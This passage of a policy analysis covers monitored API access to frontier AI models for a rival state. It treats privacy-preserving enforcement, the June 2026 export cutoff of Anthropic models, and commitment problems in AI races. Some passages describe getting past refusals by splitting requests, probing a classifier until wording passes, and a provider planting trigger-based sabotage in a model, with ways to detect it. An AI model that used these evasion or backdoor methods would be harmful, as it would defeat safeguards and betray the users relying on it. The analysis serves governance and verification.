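Developers also report on their users without being ordered to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and publicly reported since February 2024. Its stated aims include preventing authoritarian regimes from using AI to control populations or coerce other states. A rival state would want its contract to forbid OpenAI from publishing its officials' queries, and OpenAI would be reluctant to agree.

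### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

These facts create a problem for monitored access:

1. A provider can enforce its limits only if a person or a program inspects how the recipient uses the model.
2. A rival government will not let the provider inspect its sensitive work.
3. So either the provider gives up inspecting that work, or the recipient keeps it off the service.

The provider can enforce trained refusals and quotas without inspecting a rival state's queries. But the state can get around refusals by splitting a project into requests that seem harmless individually, and a quota large enough for a country's hospitals is also large enough for a weapons laboratory. Enforcing limits on a determined state therefore requires inspecting its queries.

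There is also good evidence that China would refuse to expose sensitive work. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) summarises the objections of the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei that a foreign closed model is an external black box and that using it sends data out of the country. Cheung and Wang conclude that, in Beijing's view, the government, banks and armed forces can run models offline and fine-tune them on classified data only if they have the weights. Individual officials will sometimes ignore such concerns, as the police user did, but China would be very unlikely to sign an agreement that relied on their doing so.

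The recipient would probably keep its sensitive work on domestic models. The provider might be happy with that, since it does not want to help with weapons anyway. But the recipient would have trouble deciding what counts as sensitive. Every request in the germanium example looked routine to the person who sent it. A cautious government would therefore withhold much of its ordinary work too, which would make access less valuable and so a weaker inducement.

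Engineers have proposed several ways for a provider to enforce its rules while learning little or nothing about what the recipient asks.

### Deleting the data

The simplest option is for the provider to keep no data. Its classifiers check each request as it comes in, and the provider deletes the request and the answer as soon as it has sent the answer. This costs almost nothing, but the provider can no longer find misuse spread over many sessions, and the recipient cannot confirm the deletion.

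Some queries may also be kept as training data. Developers train safety classifiers on labelled conversations with users. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) examines how an attacker could tell whether a particular conversation was in a classifier's training set. A promise to delete a ministry's queries would have to cover those that classifiers flagged, which the developer would most like to learn from.

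### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing hides the ministry's queries from the provider by using chips that encrypt the data in their memory, so that the operator of the machine cannot read it. Before sending a query, the ministry's software requests from the chip a signed statement of exactly which program it is running, a step called attestation. If the program matches a version the ministry has approved, the software sends the query, encrypted so that it can be read only inside the chip's sealed area. Sealed hosting uses the same technology to hide the weights from the recipient.

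*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that sealed hardware reduced the amount of text a model could process by only 4 to 7 percent, and described it as the only practical protection currently available for hosted models.

But the recipient has to trust the companies that make the chips and sign the statements, and most of the leading ones are American. The machines would also be in the provider's buildings, where an intelligence agency could work on them undisturbed. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from sealed chips when they had physical access to them. Even if the seal works, the provider would still see the timing and volume of requests. Its reviewers could not read anything else, so the sealed area would have to contain an automatic check.

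### Encrypted computation

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. If E(*x*) is the encrypted form of a number *x*, the developer's server can turn E(*a*) and E(*b*) into E(*a* + *b*) or E(*a* × *b*) without learning *a* or *b*. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and engineers can approximate the rest with polynomials. The developer can therefore run its model on an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted answer that only the recipient can read. The weights stay with the developer, and the recipient does not have to trust the hardware to keep its questions secret.

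The method is far too slow for this purpose. An encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it, which takes a lot of computation. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds to produce each token of an answer from Llama-3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost 14 hours. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds on one advanced AI chip, or 25.3 seconds on eight, just to process a 128-token prompt with the same model.

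Progress has been quick. You et al. ran an older language model 24.5 times as fast as a system published in 2025. But even after another speedup of that size, the 500-token answer would still take 34 minutes, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger than Llama-3-8B.

Even if computing on encrypted prompts were fast, the provider could not read the prompts to check them. It could run a classifier on the encrypted text, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the ministry could decrypt it. The provider's only remaining safeguards would be the model's trained refusals and a usage quota.

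The secrecy may not last for decades either. Smart's *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* points out that fully homomorphic encryption relies on a mathematical problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker has to recover a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error. In November 2026 Anthropic found a new attack on some structured versions of the problem. The attack requires a large quantum computer and an enormous amount of computation, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) considers it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon.

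The group was mainly assessing the official post-quantum standards, which it still recommends. The attack's advantage grows with the size of one part of the mathematical structure, which is 256 in those standards and 65,536 in a standard benchmark that You and colleagues used. This is a reason for caution about queries that must stay secret for 30 years, since the provider could store them in case the encryption is broken later. It does not mean anyone can break encrypted inference. A rival would also notice that Anthropic and OpenAI, which announced separate flaws in December, first reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose.

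### Alarms that report only violations

A classifier inside the sealed hardware could scan everything and report only the requests that break the rules, so the provider's staff would see only those. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes privacy-preserving safety audits for AI agents, whose work records can reveal much more than a single question.

Serious violations are rare, so most alarms would be false. Suppose a country sends ten million requests a day, 100 of which are violations. A classifier that catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags only one harmless request in a thousand would report 95 violations and about 10,000 harmless requests. Over a month, the provider would receive about 300,000 harmless requests that looked suspicious. To reduce false alarms to 100 a day, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only one harmless request in 100,000.

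Simple classifiers perform far worse. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested several that are small enough to run on ordinary processors. On unfamiliar data, they all scored below 0.43 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Larger classifiers can do much better, but a foreign ministry's requests would be unfamiliar to them too.

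The recipient would also want to examine the classifier, in case the provider had secretly set it to flag germanium as well as nerve agents. But a state with its own copy could test queries on it until it found wording that passed, so the provider would want to keep the classifier secret.

### A monitor both sides trust

An outside monitor could examine the classifier on behalf of both sides and review its alarms. One design would encrypt each flagged request with a key split among the provider, the recipient and the monitor, so that any two of them could open it. The provider could not read a request alone, and the recipient could not block an investigation that the monitor supported.

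The monitor would need experts who can recognise weapons research, and the provider would have to tell them what to look for, which is dangerous knowledge. The monitor's staff would be obvious targets for both countries' spies. With the split key, the provider's intelligence service would need to recruit only one person with access to the monitor's part. Every review would also take time, while an automated attack on a network may be over in hours.

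The most promising arrangement combines sealed hardware, a classifier running inside it and a shared key for the alarms. That could reasonably satisfy a tax office or a hospital network, but not a general staff, which would have to believe that American chips could keep its war plans from American intelligence. Enforcement would also be weaker, because the provider's analysts could no longer search the logs.

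### Whether the recipient can trust the answers

A provider could also use the service to mislead its customer. It could act on its government's orders and quietly give a ministry a weaker model, or add hidden instructions that slant the answers on certain topics. It could train the model to make mistakes when its input contains a trigger, such as the name of a particular shipyard. A subtle flaw in power station code would do much more harm than a slanted essay.

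There is no public evidence that an American developer has done this to a foreign government, and being caught would badly damage its business abroad. But the suspicion has some basis, since American security agencies have recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers.

A recipient can test for a weakened model without having the weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a paper on security assurance for hosted models, cites 2025 research on auditing an API for a substituted model. One simple test is to send the same questions through the official account and through an ordinary commercial account in another country. If the model normally gets 80 percent of the questions right, about 1,100 questions through each account give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 75 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a drop to 79 percent takes about 25,600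 questions per account. A state can easily afford either test, but it should mix the questions into its normal traffic, or the provider could use the full-strength model only for the tests.

Sabotage that affects only a few requests is much harder to find. If one request in 10,000 sets it off, 1,000 random tests have less than a 10 percent chance of including one, and it takes about 30,000 tests to reach 95 percent. The testers also have to recognise that the answer is wrong. More testing will not help if the trigger is a phrase they never think to use.

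Sealed hardware could sign a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would show the ministry that it was getting the same model as everyone else. The fingerprint would not reveal a trigger built into everyone's copy. The ministry can also check answers by running the code or asking a domestic model the same question. This works least well in fields where domestic models are far behind.

A government that holds the weights can test a model in private for as long as it likes, and knows that the model won't change between tests. American customers already seem to prefer having the weights when they use Chinese models. Cheung and Wang recount that Li Zixuan, a director at the Chinese developer Zhipu, said the company has to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". A Chinese ministry has at least as much reason to be wary of an American API.

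## Access that can be withdrawn

A government that uses a hosted model relies on the provider to keep it running. In June 2026 the US government cut off every foreign user of two American models at once. This is the most complete real example of how such access ends.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted defenders. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world.

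Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the document as an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department can use to require one company to get a licence without first making a general rule. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export to that person's country. Lutnick imposed the requirement "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

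Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small vetted group |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreigners | None | None |
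| 26 June | Commerce eases the limits on Mythos 5 | None | Over 100 American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | None until the next day | American organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | The public | American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Customers therefore lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. DW reported that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

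### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a model, because every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code that Fable 5 had written for the researchers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the comparison is specific enough to take seriously. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier to block the technique, which is consistent with the concern Anthropic described.

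A second explanation involves China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person familiar with the matter who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nobody has publicly explained the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Lutnick mentioned "diversion risks" in the letter that eased the limits on 26 June. This is an export-control term for technology reaching people who should not have it, and it could refer to China or to many other places. The White House may well have had the suspicion, but there is very little public evidence that it was justified.

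Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

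These explanations can all be partly true, but none depends on what most foreign customers had done. A hospital in Tokyo that followed every rule would still have lost access to Fable 5, whether the cause was a technique found in America, a suspicion about China or a quarrel in Washington.

### What allied governments lost and did next

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the order also covered foreign defenders whom Washington counts as partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

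The order also undercut a July 2025 American programme to sell allies complete packages of chips, software and models. Ball said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that such an abrupt removal showed decision-makers no longer cared about the programme's strategy.

Allied leaders tried to negotiate wider access. Lutnick led talks on the sidelines of the G7 summit in France, and governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for selected countries. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the leaders' meeting with AI companies at the summit was inconclusive. It also pointed to new efforts at independence. The European Commission had announced a package of measures on technological sovereignty, and a group including the arms maker BAE Systems planned a "fully sovereign" British frontier model.

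These plans are weak evidence that the cutoff drove anyone to build a replacement, because governments and companies do not prepare such projects in a few days. The order probably helped the projects' supporters win the argument for them. It is too early to know whether any of them will produce a model that could replace Fable 5.

### White House control of access lists

The government continued to influence access after June. On the day Commerce eased the limits on Mythos 5, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

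In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners that use their strongest cybersecurity models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* linked the change to Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary.

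In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that companies could hardly treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but the argument is strong. Trump had stated in his executive order of 2 June that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, but ten days later Commerce required a licence.

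A foreign government would also have trouble learning the rules. RUSI points out that the executive order leaves officials to decide which models it covers, using a classified threshold. By contrast, the EU AI Office's legal powers to demand access for testing are published. The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* that even American companies were confused about who qualified as a trusted partner.

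### How the June case bears on a rival

Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but obeyed it within hours. A rival state therefore has little reason to rely on a developer's promise of continued service unless the developer's government makes the same promise.

The order also hurt Americans, because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from citizens and so cut off American companies too. That gave those companies a strong reason to press for a quick solution. A rival with a dedicated government service would lack this protection, since the provider would know exactly which accounts to close and could close them without affecting American customers. Good identity checks therefore make access easier to withdraw as well as safer to offer.

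The June case shows that Washington can end access overnight and is willing to do so. We cannot infer from it how a country would cope with losing a service it had used for years, or how long a cutoff aimed at China would last. The two models involved had been on sale for three days, and customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. The government was not trying to coerce a foreign state, and it restored Fable 5 to everyone.

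### The commitment problem

Suppose the United States offered China lasting access to its best models, and China agreed in return to stop trying to develop the most advanced AI. After a few years China would be far behind. The United States could then end the access without much fear that China would catch up, and no court could make it honour the deal. China can foresee this, so it may refuse an agreement that would benefit both countries. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which one side will later gain by breaking its promise and nothing can stop it from doing so.

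The difficulty arises whichever country leads. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games that simulate an AI race, gives the example of China reaching very powerful AI first after promising to let Western states develop their own. A central challenge for any such agreement is making sure the winner keeps it.

Stafford and Trager modelled the conditions under which a deal can hold with nobody to enforce it. Their paper is still a preliminary draft from 2022, so its numerical results are best read as illustrations.

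### A model of a race between two states

Stafford and Trager imagine two states, a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of AI knowledge that they count in units. The race proceeds in rounds:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs money.
2. A state that does research may discover one new unit. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. Each discovery has some chance of being the breakthrough to "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner gains in every later round, and the loser suffers a continuing cost.
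4. If nobody has made the breakthrough, the leader decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Knowledge is more valuable to a state when its rival lacks it. Suppose each unit of knowledge is worth 2 per round. The two states split the value of a unit equally if they both have it, while the leader keeps the full value of a unit only it has. If the leader has 10 units and the laggard has 7 of them, the leader gets 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13 per round and the laggard gets 7. If the leader shares one more unit, it gets 12 and the laggard gets 8. The leader can't take the unit back, so it also gets less in every later round.

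The leader may share anyway if the laggard stops doing research in return. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older unit of knowledge, so its lead stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard starts research, the deal ends for good and both go back to competing. While the deal lasts, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets new knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

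The deal depends on the laggard's threat to resume racing. The leader keeps sharing because a laggard that is still close behind might win if the race restarted.

### Why payments can fail

If the leader offers the laggard money instead of knowledge and the laggard stops its research, the leader pulls further ahead with each discovery and the laggard's threat weakens.

In a hypothetical case, the laggard starts 2 units behind, falls one unit further behind each year, and would stop racing once it was 5 units behind.

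- At 5 units, the leader stops paying, because the laggard will not race anyway.
- At 4 units, the laggard knows that the payments are about to stop, so it starts racing while it still has a chance.
- The leader expects this and sees no point in paying at 4 units. The laggard therefore has to act at 3.
- The same reasoning applies at 3 units and then at 2, so the deal never begins.

A single large payment at the start does no better, since the laggard could take the money and carry on racing.

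Payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the laggard may expect to be paid for so long that breaking the deal isn't worthwhile. Stafford and Trager found cases in which payment works but sharing knowledge does not. Sharing knowledge works better when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far away. Discoveries clearly do come quickly in AI research. If transformative AI is close, though, the laggard can expect only a few shared discoveries before the leader wins, so a knowledge deal also becomes less attractive to it.

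The unravelling also depends on the gap growing without limit. In a newer model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), knowledge leaks from the leader to the follower and closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. Call that fraction *d*, and suppose for simplicity that the leader gains *g* units a month while the follower does no research of its own. The gap *G* then changes each month by

*g* − *dG*,

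so it stops growing when *G* = *g*/*d*. If *g* is 1 and *d* is 0.05, the gap levels off at 20 units. A payment deal might survive if a state 20 units behind could still race effectively. Leaks of this kind are common in AI, where researchers publish, change jobs and copy one another, so the case against payments is probably weaker in practice than in the original model.

### A gap neither too small nor too large

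A bigger lead only sometimes makes a race easier to prevent. It does when ordinary AI advances are worth little, because a state that is far enough behind then gives up without being offered anything. But if those advances are valuable enough, even a distant laggard keeps doing research. In that case, a laggard that is very close would rather try to win, while a leader that is very far ahead would rather stop sharing because it expects to win regardless.

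Stafford and Trager give one numerical example in which only a single gap works.

| Gap in units of knowledge | Laggard's best choice | Leader's best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Share | Race |
| 2 | Hold back | Share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Hold back | Stop sharing | Race |

In this example, the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it. With that harm cut to a quarter, no gap between the leader and the laggard produces a deal. The laggard is then willing to accept second place, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share anything. High stakes can therefore make an agreement easier, provided the leader has some reason to worry about losing.

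Recent estimates put the American lead over China at seven or eight months. The model can't be used to tell whether this lead falls inside the workable range, because it measures in discoveries rather than months and the range shifts with every assumption. It does suggest a problem for the proposal. China may be too close to give up racing in exchange for something modest, and a country too weak to compete has no threat that would make the United States keep its word.

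Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The American and Soviet negotiators at first wanted only to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. States without weapons, some of which could have built them within about a decade, insisted on receiving civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up that option, and the final text promised it. The most important point for the commitment problem is that a state keeps the nuclear knowledge it learns.

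Historians disagree about how far the treaty was a bargain of this kind, and some research has found that states that received civilian help became more likely to pursue weapons. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* acknowledges a lively debate over whether the regime has done more harm than good. Sharing knowledge is dangerous for the same reason that it is a credible reward.

### Where API access falls

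Stafford and Trager mention an API only in passing, as another way to compensate the laggard, and do not include it in their model. What follows is an inference from their reasoning.

| | Money | Shared knowledge | API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient keeps if the leader stops | Money already received | Everything the leader has shared | Finished work, experience and saved answers |
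| What happens to the gap while the recipient does no research | It grows | It stays the same | It grows, except for what the recipient learns from the answers |
| What the leader risks by stopping once it is far ahead | Very little | This situation does not arise, because the gap stays the same | Lost revenue, and little else |

API access resembles payment much more than shared knowledge, because the leader can stop it at any time and using a model does not teach the recipient how to build one. Access is worse than money for the recipient in one respect, since a country can save money and spend it later on chips and engineers, but it cannot store answers to questions it has not yet asked.

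A recipient that gives up its own programme could be left far behind if its access is withdrawn. Suppose a country is seven months behind, stops training frontier models for three years and uses American ones instead. If the access then ends, its own best model is 7 + 36 = 43 months behind. If it had instead received enough knowledge to keep pace, it would still be seven months behind. Leaks and foreign open-weight models would narrow the gap, although China could expect less help from foreign models because it produces most of the strongest open-weight models itself.

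A leader may be less likely to cut off a rival's API access than to stop paying it cash, because ending the payments saves money while ending API sales loses revenue. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide use of their best models. But the June order showed that such losses may not restrain the government that decides on a cutoff.

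Access also passes on more than money does, because a recipient with good engineers can train its own models on the model's answers and use the service to write research code. In the terms of *Agreements Have a Clock*, this raises *d*, the fraction of the gap that closes each month. If *d* rose from 0.05 to 0.10 in the example above, the gap would level off at 10 units instead of 20, and the recipient's threat to resume racing would stay stronger. Effective measures against distillation protect the provider's lead, but they also make access more like a simple payment, which the recipient has less reason to trust.

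The recipient may not know how strong its position is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which companies' internal advances become visible only after a delay. The delay reflects the gap between what AI developers have and what they release. A rival that uses the best public model could think it was seven months behind when, counting the developer's unreleased model, it was a year behind. It could then fail to notice when the leader no longer needed the deal.

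Stafford and Trager found that a deal can sometimes survive even when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. The leader hands over one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule, and a missed delivery ends the deal. A provider could similarly promise access to a new model every six months. The recipient could easily check whether the model arrived, but each new model would replace the last on the same revocable terms, so the deliveries would add nothing to what the recipient could keep.

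### Keeping a national programme as insurance

Supporters of monitored access can reasonably reply that the recipient can keep its own developers at work, as China did with BeiDou, so that a cutoff would set it back some months rather than leave it without an AI industry. But if China accepts the access and keeps developing its own AI as fast as it can, the provider has gained no restraint in return.

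A smaller programme could benefit both sides. Suppose the leader gains 10 by ending the access, because this weakens the rival, and would lose 100 if the rival overtook it. Suppose also that the rival resumes racing as soon as the access ends. The leader then does better by continuing the access it promised only while the rival's chance of overtaking it is above 10 percent.

| What the rival does during the deal | Chance of overtaking the leader if the deal ends at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
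|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops all frontier work | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Keeps a reduced programme | 40% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Continues at full speed | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

These numbers are invented. A rival that stops completely can trust the leader for less than two years, and it knows this before it signs. With the reduced programme, its chance is still 15 percent after three years, so the leader still has a reason to provide access. The leader also faces a weaker competitor than it would without the deal. If the chance eventually fell below 10 percent, this arrangement would fail too.

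It would be hard to set the right size for such a programme. The two governments might agree to limit the largest training runs while letting engineers work on smaller models. But the state would still have the staff, chips and data centres for a secret project, and legitimate work would help hide it. In another version of their model, Stafford and Trager let the laggard do secret research while still receiving knowledge. In some cases the laggard would benefit from cheating, so the leader expects it and refuses to share. This problem does not arise if transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or if accidents are common or harmful enough that secret research is not worth the risk.

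Another problem is that some states could restart their AI programmes more easily than others. A large state with thousands of AI engineers can cut its programme and still threaten to rebuild it. A smaller state may need all its engineers to keep a single developer going, so even a modest cut could end its programme for good. Such a state can hardly limit its programme and still keep it as insurance against losing access.

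The commitment problem is much milder when the rival gives up something it can quickly take back. If a state agrees to stop trying to steal weights, it can keep its hackers working on other targets and send them back if its access is cut off. If it agrees to help test models for a particular danger, it can withdraw the next day. Unless someone else can guarantee the service, revocable access is a plausible offer in exchange for concessions like these, but a poor one if the state must fall years behind in return.

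## Guarantees that could make the offer credible

The United States could make its promise of access more believable by making a cutoff slower, more expensive or less damaging. Most of the tools for this come from arms control and commercial contracts, and any of them can fail.

### Notice periods and published grounds

The easiest guarantee to give is advance warning. A proposal in Chicago Policy Review would have the US government tell allies what determines the level of capability they get, when it may restrict their access and what protects them from abrupt withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents and limit onward transfer. A rival could ask for similar rules in writing, along with a notice period.

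Advance notice can greatly reduce the loss from a cutoff. The invented agency that defends government networks loses 12,650 if its service stops without warning (60 a day for 210 days, plus 50 to switch). With 90 days' notice, it can start on a replacement immediately, so it goes without service for only 120 days and loses 60 × 120 + 50 = 7,250. The invented hospital needs 10 days to switch, so with the same notice it would lose only its switching cost.

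However, a notice period also gives a hostile recipient time to copy the model. At ten billion tokens a day, it could collect 900 billion tokens of answers in 90 days, 45 times the size of the dataset Lambert's team used for Olmo 3. The provider could cap the volume after giving notice, but this would hurt honest users while they were trying to move.

The provider also needs an exception for emergencies, such as an attack in progress. If the published grounds for cutting off access had included "national security" without defining it, they would have permitted the unexplained same-day cutoff of June 2026. A recipient would therefore want outsiders to judge within days whether an emergency was real.

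### Small steps and treaties

States that distrust each other can trade a little at a time. Suppose each side's full concession is worth 100 to the other. If they exchange everything at once, a state that cheats can take 100 and give nothing. If they exchange it in ten steps, a state that cheats gains about 10 and forfeits the rest of the deal.

A step-by-step exchange works best when both sides can undo each step equally easily. The provider can end or restore access in a minute, but a state that has paused its training runs for a year cannot recover the lost time.

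In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran made a reversible concession in return for relief from sanctions. It agreed not to enrich uranium beyond 3.67 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 although Iran was complying, according to the Arms Control Association's *US-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Iran then enriched uranium to as much as 60 percent, according to AFP's *Uranium enrichment* (2025). Because Iran had kept its enrichment programme, it could respond when the deal collapsed, but this did not stop the United States from leaving.

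A treaty would make a cutoff politically harder, because the Senate would have approved the promise and the president would have to renounce it openly. But most treaties allow withdrawal, and Congress can override a treaty in American law by passing a later statute.

Congress might help more by exempting the service from orders like the one in June unless the government met stated conditions. The developer could then ask a court to block an unlawful order. But American judges usually defer to the government on national security, and Congress seems unlikely to pass such a law for China's benefit.

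### Money held by a third party

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds money or property and hands it over when agreed conditions are met. The provider state could deposit a large sum, which the recipient would receive after a wrongful cutoff. Let *G* be what the provider gains from the cutoff, *D* the deposit and *r* the chance that the judges order payment. The deposit deters a cutoff when

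*rD* > *G*.

If the gain is worth $20 billion and the chance of payment is one half, the deposit must exceed $40 billion. In a serious crisis, no plausible deposit would be enough, since a government preparing for war would pay $40 billion to weaken its opponent's cyber defences. A smaller deposit could still compensate the recipient by paying for its move to another model.

### Something to withhold in return

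A recipient's access is safer if the recipient controls something the provider needs. Chicago Policy Review lists as examples the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC's chip factories, and the Gulf states' capital and energy. China has rare earths. An agreement could explicitly tie deliveries of such goods to continued access.

This leverage tends to weaken over time because, according to Chicago Policy Review, the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington faces to produce the same goods at home. Linking the two goods also means that a dispute over one can disrupt trade in the other, so a quarrel over a ministry's suspended account could end up closing a car factory. Some countries, such as North Korea, have almost nothing to withhold.

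### Operation by an international body

Ho and colleagues imagine the international body that would share safe AI as a partnership between governments and companies, modeled partly on a nuclear fuel reserve in Kazakhstan. The body could buy access from existing developers or fund new systems. Ho and colleagues warn that any system capable of protecting countries against dangerous AI might itself be exceptionally easy to misuse, so the body would need strict controls on where the system's weights could go.

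If the body bought access from an American developer, the US government could order the developer to stop serving it, but holding the weights itself would give spies another place to steal them from.

The offer's credibility also depends on whose law applies. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* compares two European uranium enrichment companies. Eurodif had partners from five countries but operated under French law alone, while Urenco operates under an agreement among Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. An AI body that could resist a single government would need something like Urenco's agreement, with the United States as a party. The United States would then give up the sole control that makes monitored access attractive to it.

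### A sealed copy of the weights

The most ambitious guarantee is to put the model itself in escrow. Companies that license important software sometimes deposit the source code with a third party in case the supplier goes bankrupt. A version for AI could work like this:

1. The developer stores an encrypted copy of the weights in a vault in a neutral country, and replaces it whenever it releases a new model.
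2. The provider, the recipient and an arbiter each hold part of the key, and any two parts open the file.
3. The recipient checks that the copy is genuine. Sealed hardware could run it on test questions so that the recipient can compare the answers with those of the live service.
4. If the provider ends access, the arbiter decides whether it had valid grounds.
5. If it did not, the arbiter and the recipient open the file together.

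A recipient that had the model weights would no longer need the provider's goodwill. It would still need enough chips to run the model, and its copy would start to go out of date on the day of its release.

The provider would face much greater risks. Since two parts open the file and the recipient already holds one, its spies would need to recruit only the arbiter. A recipient that wanted the weights might also try to provoke an unjustified cutoff by behaving suspiciously while staying within the rules. In a real emergency, the provider might hesitate to end access for fear of losing the model for good.

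An example with invented numbers shows how close this comes to handing over the weights. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that the provider ends access, and an even chance that the arbiter then rules against it. The chance of a lawful release is then 5 percent a year, or 23 percent over five years. If there is also a 2 percent chance each year that someone steals the copy from the vault, the five-year chance of release or theft is 30 percent. The provider could lower this figure by never ending access, but it would then give up the ability to revoke access, which was a main reason for keeping the weights.

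The developer could reduce the danger by depositing an older model trained without dangerous material, but such a copy would be worth little to China.

### Nuclear fuel in place of enrichment

States have tried several of these guarantees before when supplying nuclear fuel. The technology that enriches uranium to between 3 and 5 percent for power reactors can also enrich it to the about 90 percent needed for weapons, so governments worried about the spread of nuclear weapons have offered fuel to countries that might otherwise enrich their own. As with monitored access, the recipient would get the product without the means of making it.

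In 1974 the shah of Iran bought into a foreign uranium enrichment plant, Eurodif, by lending France's atomic energy commission $1 billion to build it. The deal would have entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of the enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. After the 1979 revolution, Iran itself cancelled the agreement because Ayatollah Khomeini was not initially interested in nuclear power.

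Iran then fought over the loan for more than a decade, and a settlement at the end of 1991 gave it $1.6 billion including interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990, and Iran never received any fuel from Eurodif.

Iran kept an indirect stake in Eurodif through its 40 percent share of a company that owned a quarter of Eurodif. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that this stake gave Iran no right to take uranium and no access to the technology. France was also blocking Iran's dividends because of United Nations sanctions.

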